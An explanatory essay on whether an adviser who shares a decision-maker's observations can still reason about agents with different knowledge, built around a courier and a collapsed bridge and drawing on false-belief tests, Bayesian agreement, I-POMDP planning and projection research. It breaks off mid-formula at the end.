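# Can an adviser who shares the decision-maker's environment and experience still reason about other agents' perspectives?

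## The question and the ideas it needs

An adviser is an agent, human or artificial, that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to the decision-maker, the agent that receives the advice and acts. Good advice often depends on what other people will do, which depends on what they believe. A good adviser therefore needs some theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Here, the adviser and decision-maker have a shared history, meaning that they have been in the same environment and made the same observations, and the adviser knows exactly what the decision-maker knows. The question is whether such an adviser can still reason correctly about agents that made different observations.

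Philosophers, developmental psychologists and AI researchers have worked on parts of this problem. Nobody seems to have tested it directly with an experiment that varies both the adviser's shared history and the other agent's separate experience, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Suppose an adviser and a decision-maker run a delivery depot above a river. At noon they both watch the bridge below them collapse. A courier left at eleven with a parcel for the far bank, but she had several stops to make first, and by noon she was out of sight and earshot of the river. The depot can telephone the stops. The decision-maker asks the adviser whether the parcel will arrive by evening.

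The adviser and the decision-maker watched the bridge fall together, so telling the decision-maker that it is down would be useless. The adviser could usefully recognise that the courier did not see it fall, still expects to cross, and will keep heading for the river until something stops her. Will the adviser realise this, and if so, what should it say, and to whom?

### Advice about the courier and advice to the courier

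The adviser could face either of two tasks. In the first, it speaks to the decision-maker about a third party. For example, it might say that the courier will reach the river, find no bridge and lose the afternoon, so the decision-maker should send a duplicate parcel by the ferry downstream. The adviser and the decision-maker know the same things, including that the bridge has collapsed, but the courier doesn't know about the collapse. In the second task, the adviser speaks to the courier herself, by telephone at her next stop. The collapse is now privileged information, meaning that one party to the conversation knows about it and the other doesn't.

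An adviser that overlooks the courier's ignorance makes a different mistake in each case. When it advises the decision-maker, it gives a bad forecast, perhaps that the courier will divert to the ferry of her own accord. When it advises the courier, it gives sound advice that baffles her. She doesn't know the bridge has fallen, so "Take the ferry" sounds like a pointless detour, and she may well ignore it.

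The adviser also uses the truth differently in the two tasks. To forecast the courier's route, it has to set aside what it knows about the bridge and reason from her belief, which it knows is wrong. To advise her, it needs both the fact, to work out the right route, and her mistake, to work out what to tell her. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for AI models that coordinate a group. A plan based on someone's outdated belief can correctly reflect that person's outlook and still fail, and a coordinator can also pass on the missing news before it assigns any work. In one of their scheduling problems, the same timetable for five meetings is the best available according to one participant's calendar but impossible according to another's, because only the second participant has heard that a slot is no longer free.

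In practice the tasks can run together. The best thing to tell the decision-maker may be "ring the courier".

### The false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees attribute purposes and knowledge to people. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because attributing one yields predictions about behaviour. The term has since been used inconsistently. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, consulted a panel of specialists and recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability and "theory of mind" only for exercising it through everyday principles about how minds work. Much of the work on AI still uses "theory of mind" in the broad sense, and the general ability is the one that matters for advisers.

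Psychologists test for this ability using a false belief, one that another agent holds and that the person taking the test knows to be untrue. If the courier's belief about the bridge were true, an adviser could describe the belief correctly just by describing the bridge.

In the classic version, as Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith describe it in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket has answered from Sally's belief, while one who points to the box has answered from the child's own knowledge. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, because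 a child who gets either wrong may not have followed the story. The experimenter then repeats the story with a new hiding place, the experimenter's pocket, to distinguish children who point to wherever the marble is from children who just favour the box.

The bridge story has the same structure as the Sally-Anne test. The courier corresponds to Sally, the collapse to Anne moving the marble, and the adviser to the child. The child and the experimenter who asks the question both saw the marble move, so they share a history, as the adviser and the decision-maker do. But the test doesn't involve advice, because nobody has to act on the child's answer about where Sally will look.

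By asking about Sally, the experimenter also shows the child that Sally's view is the one that matters. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates two steps. An agent must first notice that the situation calls for modelling another mind apart from its own, and only then can it infer what that mind contains. A wrong answer may come from a failure at either step, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which. At the depot, the decision-maker asks about a parcel and nobody mentions the courier's beliefs, so the adviser has to notice unprompted that they matter.

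Once the adviser has noticed this, the inference is short. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, trace the logic of such stories to a "principle of inertia", by which an agent's belief persists until the agent gets information to the contrary. The courier believed at eleven that the bridge was standing, and she has learned nothing on the road to change that, so she still believes it. The weak point is the premise that she has learned nothing, since a passing driver may have told her the news. An adviser that never considers what she could have learned is applying the principle without checking that its condition holds.

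Judging what someone sees is simpler than judging what they believe. Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out that a person can work out what is in someone's line of sight by spatial skill alone, without attributing any belief. Psychologists also distinguish judging whether someone sees a thing from judging how it looks to them. *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* (Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 6 that looks like a 9 from another position. An adviser could know that a ferryman saw the broken bridge and still be wrong about what he thought it was.

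### Beliefs about beliefs

The courier's belief that the bridge is standing is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. People also hold second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. Braüner and colleagues compare two versions of the Sally and Anne story, one for each kind of belief. In the second-order version, Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not realise it. The experimenter asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, although Sally knows the marble has moved. To answer correctly, the child has to see that Anne is applying the principle of inertia to Sally. Anne supposes that Sally has learned nothing new and so still believes what she did before.

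The courier has beliefs of this kind too. When she left, she knew that the decision-maker expected the parcel to cross the river by evening. At noon the decision-maker stopped expecting it. She doesn't know this and still supposes that everyone at the depot is content. If the decision-maker proposes to wait until she rings for new instructions, the adviser should say that she has no reason to ring before she reaches the river.

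Most advice needs only two steps of nesting, though more are possible ("she thinks that he thinks that she knows"). Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

### Projection and egocentric error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a long dispute between two accounts of how people work out what others believe. According to theory-theory, people apply tacit general principles, such as that someone who faces an object in good light will see it, or that someone who wants a result and believes an action will bring it about will tend to take that action. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model, imagining themselves in the other person's position and observing what they would think or decide. Many theorists now combine the two.

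Simulation starts from the self, so it is especially relevant to an adviser with a shared history. On the simulationist account, people by default attribute their own current state of mind, such as a belief or reaction, to the other person without adjustment. This is called projection, and it often works well enough between people in the same situation. An adviser that projects its belief about the bridge onto the decision-maker will be right every time, with no effort and no sign that it is taking a shortcut. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) adopts a form of projection as a design principle, proposing that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking process to simulate that agent.

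The same shortcut fails with the courier. An adviser that assumes she knows about the bridge makes an egocentric error, which means treating one's own knowledge as though another agent shared it. This tendency is also called the curse of knowledge. To avoid it, a simulator has to "quarantine" some of its own beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, by keeping them out of its reasoning in the other agent's role.

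Setting aside the news about the bridge may still not be enough to predict what the courier will do. Premack and Woodruff described an alternative to a full theory of mind that they called empathy, in which the observer works out what it would do in the other's predicament and gives that as the answer. They also saw how to detect it, since an observer whose choice does not depend on who the other person is is consulting only itself. An adviser might understand that the courier has not heard about the bridge and still mispredict what happens at the riverbank, because the adviser would look for a ferry and this courier would go home.

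Projection can also be partial. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until they reach an estimate that seems plausible. Because they start from their own view, the first plausible estimate tends to be too close to it. The adviser might start with "the bridge is down", remember that the courier was away, move to "she has probably heard by now", and stop there.

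### What counts as reasoning well

Reasoning well about another agent means judging what the agent believes, predicting what it will do, and changing the advice accordingly. An adviser can do any one of these without the others.

Beliefs produce actions only in combination with goals and habits, so the adviser may judge the courier's belief correctly and still mispredict her. For example, it may correctly infer that she thinks the bridge is standing but fail to account for her habit of spending Friday nights at the last village before the river.

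A correct prediction need not rest on a judgement about belief. An adviser that has seen the courier take the bridge every working day can predict from routine that the courier will take it again. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) explicitly allow in *Position* that a predictor may rely on something that merely correlates with what the other agent is actually considering. The Sally and Anne test has the same gap, because the experimenter asks for a prediction and infers the judgement about belief from the answer. That inference is reasonable when no routine in the story gives the answer away.

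An adviser can also get the belief and the prediction right and still give the same advice as before. Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to them. They measure literal theory of mind by the distance between predicted and actual actions. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that the best response to the particular partner would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over all rounds.

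In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player can predict an opponent perfectly and still have high regret. Suppose the opponent plays Rock a hundred times in a row, and the player forecasts Rock every time but keeps choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. With one point for a win, zero for a tie and minus one for a loss, the player averages zero points per round, while always playing Paper would have scored one. The regret is one point per round, or about a hundred points over the match, because the player didn't use the forecasts to choose moves.

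An adviser plays no rounds itself, so the natural measure of its performance is the loss to whoever follows its advice. An adviser might correctly say, when asked, that the courier expects to cross, yet still tell the customer to expect the parcel by evening. Its literal theory of mind would be intact, but the customer would get no parcel. Applied theory of mind means using a correct judgement of another's beliefs to predict, act or advise. It needs to be tested separately from the ability to state that judgement.

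An adviser can also give good advice without reasoning about the recipient's perspective. If it tells everyone about the collapse in every conversation, it will serve the courier very well without having considered what anyone knows. An experimenter could detect this by comparing what the adviser tells the courier with what it tells the decision-maker, who doesn't need to be told. If the two messages are the same, the adviser probably didn't take the recipient's knowledge into account.

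### Same place, same evidence, same reasoning

To say that an adviser has "the same experience" as the decision-maker is ambiguous, and the notation of Yin and colleagues helps to clear it up. They begin with the events in the world. An access rule picks out the evidence that a given agent obtained, by observation or by message, and an update rule combines that evidence with the agent's starting beliefs. Leaving out some detail, it comes to this:

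evidence = Access(agent, events)

belief = Update(starting belief, evidence)

Two agents share an environment if the same events happen around both of them. They share observations if they have access to the same evidence, and they share a way of reasoning if they update their beliefs in the same way.

An adviser that was in the depot's back room at noon shares the decision-maker's environment but lacks the crucial observation, so it would have to be told about the bridge. A shared history requires the same environment and observations, but the reasoning may differ. A person and a program can watch the same footage of a half-fallen bridge, and the person may conclude that the road is closed while the program counts the standing half as usable. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn note in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024) that machines do not perceive,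 memorise or reason in the way people do. An AI adviser may therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so projection can fail even when applied to the decision-maker.

The opposite combination can arise with the courier. If she and the adviser trained together and think alike, the adviser can run her evidence through its own reasoning and largely trust the result, because it only has to correct for the difference in situation. With a courier who thinks differently, it has to correct for the person as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone predicting an acquaintance's vote finds one candidate the obvious choice, then recalls how the acquaintance talks and dresses and imagines a different sort of person voting. A program that advises people might need a lot of this second kind of correction, though it might need little when reasoning about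 a copy of itself.

Van der Meulen and colleagues define common ground as information that the parties share and know they share. An adviser and a decision-maker who watch the collapse side by side have common ground about the bridge. If they had watched from separate windows, each would know that it fell but couldn't assume that the other knew. Following the psychologist Herbert Clark, van der Meulen and colleagues treat common ground as a default that lets people act together with little thought about each other's minds, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. Active modelling of other minds starts when something breaks the default, such as a car coming the wrong way. At the depot, nothing breaks it, because the decision-maker confirms everything the adviser takes for granted, and the one person whose behaviour would reveal the difference in perspective is several miles away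 making deliveries.

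## What theory says about shared experience

In the standard model of ideal reasoning, a Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every way the world might be. After each observation, the agent raises the probability of the possibilities that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. The resulting probabilities, called the posterior, depend only on the prior and the observations. If the adviser and the decision-maker are both Bayesian and have the same prior and observations, they will agree on everything, including the state of the bridge and the chance that the parcel arrives by evening.

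The shared prior is a substantial assumption. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, credits the argument for it to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann's theorem shows that two people with the same prior but different information must have equal posteriors on a question if those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

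Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who sees one toss come up heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Suppose two people each toss the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

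Now suppose that both people watch the same toss, and it comes up heads. Both arrive at 2/3. If one of them announces "two thirds", the other learns nothing and shouldn't change their estimate. A listener who thought the announcement was based on a separate toss would count two heads and move to 3/4, even though there was only one toss.

An adviser who shares the decision-maker's history can only announce what the decision-maker's own evidence already supports, but it can still contribute computation or attention. Aumann notes that even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as disregarding unpleasant information, and an adviser can correct such errors. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) point out in *Fact-Free Learning* that people can also learn by noticing a regularity in facts they already know. They explain this partly by computational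 difficulty, since even with all the data it is hard to find a small set of variables that accounts for a given share of the variation.

The decision-maker at the depot saw the bridge fall and knows when the courier left. These two facts imply that the courier is heading for a river she can't cross, but a decision-maker busy with the afternoon's orders may not have connected them. "She doesn't know about the bridge" would then be very useful advice, even though it contains no new evidence.

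### Working out what the courier knows

Sharing a history with one agent does not prevent the adviser from working out the beliefs of another. Aumann represents a person's information by grouping together the possible states of the world that the person can't tell apart. Two people with a shared history have the same groups. The courier was out of sight and earshot of the river at noon and can't tell whether the bridge fell, so her groups are coarser.

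Suppose everyone started the day thinking the bridge had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing. The adviser is now certain that it has collapsed. The courier's probability is still 1 in 1,000, and the adviser can calculate that figure without becoming less certain itself. It only has to combine the shared prior with her information instead of its own.

The calculation is harder if the adviser doesn't know what she has observed. A passing driver may have told her that the bridge is down, for example. Aumann points out that a full description of a state of the world can include how each person gets information, so the adviser can split "the bridge is down" into two possibilities, one in which she has heard and one in which she hasn't. If the adviser gives the first a probability of 30%, it thinks there is a 30% chance that she is sure the bridge is down and a 70% chance that she is almost sure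 it is standing.

The adviser would be wrong to average these and conclude that the courier is about 30% confident the bridge is down. A courier who was 30% confident might phone ahead to check, but neither of the couriers the adviser has in mind would see a need to.

The adviser therefore has to notice that it needs to estimate what the other agent observed, and its estimate has to be reasonable. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, treats a difference in information as a precondition for useful theory of mind, on the grounds that without one there is nothing to reason about. Gurney also distinguishes between a difference existing and an agent recognizing it. The model concerns conflict, but the distinction also applies at the depot, where the adviser's dealings with the decision-maker never reveal a difference.

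### Planning with a model of the courier

The adviser needs a theory of action under uncertainty to turn beliefs about the courier into a decision about whether to warn her. The usual one is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that gets only imperfect observations of the state of the world and chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible over time.

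A standard example is the tiger game, in which a player faces two doors, one with a prize behind it and the other with a tiger. The player gains 10 by opening the prize door and loses 100 by opening the tiger door. The player can also listen for growls, which loses 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the chance of meeting the tiger is below 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected payoff from opening is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as from listening.

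A POMDP does not model other agents separately from the environment. If a second player is also opening doors, and the tiger moves at random whenever a door is opened, the first player has to treat these moves as noise. Growls from a few turns ago then become much less useful for locating the tiger, and the first player can't learn anything about the second. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) solves this with the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which the agent is uncertain both about the world and about which model of the other agent is correct. The paper shows that plans made this way are at least as good as plans that treat the other agent as noise, and usually better.

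| Part of the I-POMDP | What it contains | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive states | Every pairing of a state of the world with a model of the other agent | "Bridge down, courier has heard" and "bridge down, courier expects to cross" |
| Actions | What each agent can do | The adviser can warn or stay silent; the courier can carry on, divert or go home |
| Transition function | The chance of each change in the world, given what everyone does | If she carries on, she will probably reach the river before evening |
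| Observations | What the adviser might see or hear | A telephone call from one of her stops |
| Observation function | The chance of each observation, given the state and the actions | She is more likely to ring if she has run into trouble |
| Reward function | How good or bad each outcome is for the adviser | A wasted trip is bad, and a message has a small cost |

The models of the other agent come in two kinds. A "subintentional" model predicts behaviour, such as the courier taking the bridge every working day, without attributing any beliefs to her. An "intentional" model attributes beliefs and preferences to her and assumes that she acts rationally on them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call everything in an intentional model except the beliefs a "frame", which includes her preferences, the actions open to her and what she can observe. If the courier and the adviser have the same frame, the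 adviser can model her by changing only the beliefs.

After each time step the adviser revises its beliefs about both the world and the courier. For each possibility it had in mind, it predicts what she would have done and how the world would have changed, and checks the prediction against its own latest observation. It then considers each thing she might have observed, weighted by how likely she was to observe it, and works out how her beliefs would have changed in response. Leaving out the normalisation that makes the probabilities add up to one, this amounts to:

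new weight = old weight × chance of her action × chance of the change in the world × chance of the adviser's observation × chance that she observed something that would give her this belief

The adviser sums the result over all the earlier possibilities that could have led to the new one. The last factor depends on the courier's separate history. An adviser that uses its own observations there instead of hers makes an egocentric error, even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

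Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents cannot read or directly change each other's models. The adviser can therefore change the courier's mind only by giving her something to observe, such as a telephone call. This works only if the call reaches her and she draws the right conclusion from it.

All this takes a lot of computation. The courier may have beliefs about the adviser, including beliefs about what the adviser believes about her, and so on without limit. Exact solutions are then impossible to compute in general, so in practice the nesting has to stop at some level. Even then, an agent that considers M models at each of l levels must solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or 10,000 for ten models and four levels. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory needed also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and one of the better methods of the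 time found good plans for an agent dealing with four others.

Deep nesting may not be worth the effort anyway. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents with different depths of theory of mind playing four competitive games, including Rock, Paper, Scissors and a bidding game. Agents that modelled their opponent's beliefs clearly beat agents that didn't, and agents that also modelled what the opponent believed about them did better still. A third level added little, even though competition usually gives more reason for deep nesting than advice does.

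The I-POMDP shows that reasoning about an agent with a different history is a well-defined problem, and that sharing a history with the decision-maker does not prevent an adviser from solving it. Whether real people or programs come close to the solution is an empirical question.

### The value of a warning

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the courier has already heard about the bridge. A wasted trip to the river would cost the depot 5, and a message costs 1. Assume that she will change her route if she knows about the collapse, however she found out. A warning then saves the wasted trip in the 70% of cases in which she hasn't heard:

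value of warning = 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5

The adviser should therefore warn her. If it assumes that she knows what it knows, it replaces the 0.7 with 0, values a warning at −1, and stays silent. Its silence leaves the depot 2.5 worse off on average, while the adviser believes it has left the depot 1 better off. The same calculation is correct for the decision-maker, who does know what the adviser knows.

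The adviser needs only a rough estimate of the chance that she has heard. The penalty for sending a message is a fifth of the penalty for a wasted trip, so a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance that she hasn't heard is above 20%. An adviser that starts from its own knowledge and adjusts only partway, to a 75% chance that she has heard, will still warn her, but one that stops at 90% won't. Projection therefore does the most damage when the penalty for messages is high or the adviser barely adjusts.

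New evidence can change the estimate. Suppose the courier rings at two o'clock about a wrong address and doesn't mention the bridge. If she would have mentioned it nine times out of ten had she known, the probability that she has heard falls from 0.3 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7), or about 0.04, and the value of a warning rises to about 3.8. An adviser that started out certain she knew would keep the same estimate after the call, because Bayesian updating can't change a probability of one.

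The calculation also assumes that she will believe the message. If there is only a 50% chance that she acts on it, the value drops to 0.7 × 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 0.75, and below about 29% the message isn't worth sending. This is a reason to tell her why she should change her route. In another of Aumann's examples, someone who has seen three heads and one tail should put the chance of heads at 2/3, the same as someone who has seen a single head. A listener who hears only "two thirds" can't tell how much evidence is behind it and may give more weight to their own. She likewise can't tell how much evidence is behind "Take the ferry" unless the message includes it, as in "I watched the bridge fall at noon."

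Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, tested a program that made this kind of egocentric assumption. They had 240 people play a game in which two sides negotiate over territory and sometimes fight. The program modelled the human players as though they knew the odds and costs of battle, although only the program had this information.

In one version of the game, a player holding 28% of the territory could attack after the program rejected an offer. An attack had a 9% chance of winning everything, a 9% chance of losing everything and an 82% chance of leaving the territory unchanged. It also used up troops, which the program counted as 2% of the territory. An attack was therefore worth 9 + 0.82 × 28 − 2, or about 30, compared with 28 for holding back. The program predicted that players would attack every time, but they did so only 43% of the time. It correctly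 predicted people's offers in 84% of cases in one version of the game but only 21% in another.

Many of these errors didn't hurt the program's results, and some helped. This counts in favour of simple models, since a wrong belief about someone matters only if it changes what one does. But the program was the players' opponent. An adviser also has to count the losses of the person it is advising, so an error that helps a negotiator may harm an adviser's client.

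### When one's own case is evidence

Predicting other people's attitudes from one's own, known as projection, can also be statistically sound. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, examined the common assumption that people predict others' attitudes less accurately because they rely too heavily on their own. In 1989, Robyn Dawes defended projection with a Bayesian argument. Krueger and Clement (1994) explained that argument in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* using an urn of 100 chips.

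Each chip is red or blue, and every number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the chance that it will be blue is 1/2. Someone then draws a blue one. This makes the mostly blue urns more likely and the mostly red ones less likely. An urn with 80 blue chips, for example, goes from a probability of 0.0099 to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 0.0158. Averaging over all the urns with their new probabilities gives a chance of about 2/3 that another chip will be blue. For a large population, the general formula after n draws of which k are blue is:

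estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The same reasoning applies if the chips are people and the colour is a belief or reaction. If I know nothing about how common a reaction is, and can regard myself as a random draw from the population, then my own reaction raises my estimate of the share of people who have it from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone with the opposite reaction should lower their estimate to 1/3. We would disagree about how common the reaction is, even though we were both reasoning correctly.

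Projection can improve predictions across many questions at once, because most people are in the majority on most things. Krueger and Clement imagine four film actors, two liked by 70% of people and two liked by 30%. If liking one actor is independent of liking another, 65% of people will have preferences that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% will have preferences that correlate negatively. Someone who doesn't know which of their tastes are unusual does best to assume that none of them are.

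One's own reaction should count for less as evidence about other people accumulates. If nineteen other people have all reacted the same way, the estimate of how common that reaction is should be 21/22 if one's own reaction matches theirs and 20/22 if it doesn't, a difference of less than five percentage points. Krueger and Clement found that people give their own reactions much more weight than that.

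How well the argument works for the adviser at the depot depends on what the adviser projects onto the courier. The adviser believes the bridge is down because it was watching at noon, and the courier wasn't. The adviser is therefore far from a random draw as evidence of what she believes, and the step from 1/2 to 2/3 doesn't apply. The argument works better for reactions that have little to do with what either of them saw. If the adviser would rather look for a ferry than go home, and knows nothing else about couriers, it has some reason to think the courier would too.

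The adviser might then notice that the decision-maker would also look for a ferry. Treating this as a second independent draw gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 3/4. But if the two reason alike because they share a history, the decision-maker would agree whether most people look for ferries or hardly anyone does, so the agreement is no evidence about the courier and the estimate should stay at 2/3. Ten advisers with the same history and way of reasoning would still count as one draw, although counting them separately would give 11/12.

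Real advisers and decision-makers don't reason identically, so their agreement may carry a little information, in which case the right figure lies between 2/3 and 3/4. But the amount of information is easy to overestimate, because an adviser that has only ever worked with one decision-maker will have seen its reactions confirmed thousands of times by someone with the same experience.

### Simulation and theory

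These calculations don't explain how an adviser gets its model of the courier. Simulation theory holds that people use their own minds as the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it took its modern form in 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published separate papers criticising theory-theory. Simulation theory and theory-theory make different predictions about an adviser with a shared history.

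Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, describe how a simulator runs imaginary mental states through its own decision-making process. To predict what the courier will do, the adviser would pretend to believe that the bridge is standing and see what it decided. An advantage of this method is that it needs no separate store of knowledge about how people think. If the courier thinks like the adviser, the simulation should also reproduce their shared mistakes in reasoning. When the adviser misjudges what she knows, it should tend to overestimate it, because it may fail to set aside its own knowledge while pretending.

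According to theory-theory, the adviser would apply general knowledge about minds, such as the rule that people who didn't witness an event don't know about it. The adviser's accuracy would depend on how good its rules are, and it could overestimate or underestimate what others know. If it applied the rule about witnessing too rigidly, for example, it would overestimate the courier's ignorance.

On this account, a long shared history could also do harm by leaving the adviser too little to learn from. Gurney and colleagues describe a common version of theory-theory in which children develop and test theories of other people as scientists do. An adviser that had only ever dealt with someone who knew everything it knew would have no examples from which to learn that people who miss an event may not know about it. It would have to get that rule from another source, such as books, or from an innate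 capacity. Some theorists think that part of the ability to reason about other minds is innate.

In *Against Simulation*, Saxe (2005) uses people's mistakes about others' reasoning to argue that they rely on an intuitive theory of the mind, much as they rely on a naive theory of physics. If observers simulated that reasoning with the same mental processes, they should reproduce its quirks. When they instead mispredict it in consistent ways, they are probably using an incorrect theory.

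This is a good argument against the idea that observers simply resonate with the people they watch, but a weaker one against the idea that they simulate those people from the wrong inputs. An adviser that fails to set aside what it saw at noon will also make a consistent error, even if its simulation process works perfectly.

Egocentric errors don't settle the dispute in favour of simulation either. Gurney and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist Alan Leslie in which a specialised mechanism attributes true beliefs to other people by default, and a separate process has to override it when someone's belief is false. If the override failed, the adviser would assume that the courier knew about the bridge, just as a careless simulator would. A better test would be whether the adviser does worse with couriers who reason differently from it than with those who reason like it, even when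 it knows exactly what they have observed. Simulation theory predicts that it will, unless it corrects for the difference, while theory-theory predicts that it will do equally well with both groups, provided its general knowledge covers both.

A program can combine simulation with theory. Gurney and colleagues discuss PsychSim, the platform on which Pynadath and colleagues built their negotiator. Its agents predict what another agent will do by running their own decision procedure, as in simulation, on the goals and beliefs they attribute to that agent, as a theorist would. The negotiator went wrong because its designers gave it the wrong attributions. They deliberately left out the players' uncertainty to keep the model simple, and no decision procedure could have made up for that omission.

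### What behaviour leaves open

The adviser can reason forward from what the courier observed and also backward from what she does. Reasoning backward is called inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's beliefs and goals by finding the ones that would make its observed actions sensible. Several working programs rely on it.

Suppose the adviser sees the courier heading for the river at three o'clock. The courier may think the bridge is still standing. She may know it has fallen and want to see the wreckage. Or she may know it has fallen and still want to deliver the parcel, but not have thought about how to get across. All three explanations predict that she would head for the river, so seeing her go there doesn't help the adviser choose between them. The right advice depends on which one is true. Telling her about the collapse would help only if she hasn't heard, and if she has planned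 badly, she needs to hear about the ferry.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, since for any behaviour one can define a planner that produces it whatever the agent wants.

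Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Someone could explain everything the courier does by saying that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless, that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, or that she wants the exact opposite and is perfectly incompetent. These explanations are absurd, but they are very short to state once her behaviour is known. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of her goals and limitations would be more complicated than any of them. Their result holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't solve the problem by itself.

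To get any further, the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and failings and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. Projection is an obvious source, since the adviser can assume that the courier wants roughly what it would want and plans about as well as it does.

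The players' behaviour in the negotiation game was ambiguous in this way. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that people may have attacked less often than the program predicted because they gave more weight to their troops than it did. They also suggest that the players, who didn't know the odds, may have underestimated what they stood to gain. The number of attacks fits both explanations, although the first is about the players' goals and the second is about their beliefs.

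The adviser at the depot knows when the courier left and roughly where she has been, so it has evidence about her beliefs that doesn't depend on any assumption about what she wants. An observer who has only her behaviour to go on lacks this evidence. If the adviser also assumes that she wants to deliver the parcel and plans reasonably well, it can learn more about her beliefs by watching her. For instance, seeing her pass the turning for the ferry would suggest that she hasn't heard.

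The adviser could also ask her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against taking people's accounts of their own rationality at face value, because even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. Asking whether she has heard about the bridge is safer than asking why she is going that way, although the adviser still has to assume that she will answer honestly. If asking takes no more effort than telling, the adviser can do both in one call, saying that the bridge fell at noon and asking which way she now plans to go. If she still plans to go to the river, the adviser will know that it had more to explain than the collapse.

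## Experiments on people who share much of their knowledge

In theory, an adviser can reason correctly about the courier no matter how much it shares with the decision-maker. Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of whether people who share a lot with a partner get worse at noticing the few things the partner doesn't know. For example, an adviser who has worked beside the decision-maker for years might read a notice about new ferry times and forget to mention it, even though the decision-maker hasn't seen it.

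### Names that only one person knows

Wu and Keysar (2007), in *The effect of information overlap on communication effectiveness*, taught pairs of people invented names for unfamiliar shapes. Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011) describe the design in *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*. One member of each pair, the speaker, learned 24 names. The partner learned 18 of them alongside the speaker in the high-overlap condition and 6 in the low-overlap condition. The speaker then had to get the partner to pick one shape out of three, either by using its name, which was shorter but meaningless to a partner who hadn't learned it, or by describing it.

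Speakers used names more often for shapes whose names they had learned with their partners, so they were paying some attention to what their partners knew. But high-overlap speakers used more of the names that only they knew than low-overlap speakers did, and they confused their partners more often. According to Live Science's *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication*, people in high-overlap pairs were twice as likely to ask for clarification, although the speakers knew how much their partners had learned. Wu and Keysar suggested that speakers don't track each name separately, but judge how much knowledge they share with their partner overall and, if it is a lot, assume the partner knows what they know.

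That can be a sensible rule for someone with an imperfect memory. Suppose a speaker has forgotten whether the partner learned a particular name. The chance that the partner knows it is 18/24, or 75%, with high overlap and 6/24, or 25%, with low overlap. Using the name on its own is worthwhile if:

chance partner knows it × effort saved > chance partner doesn't × cost of confusion

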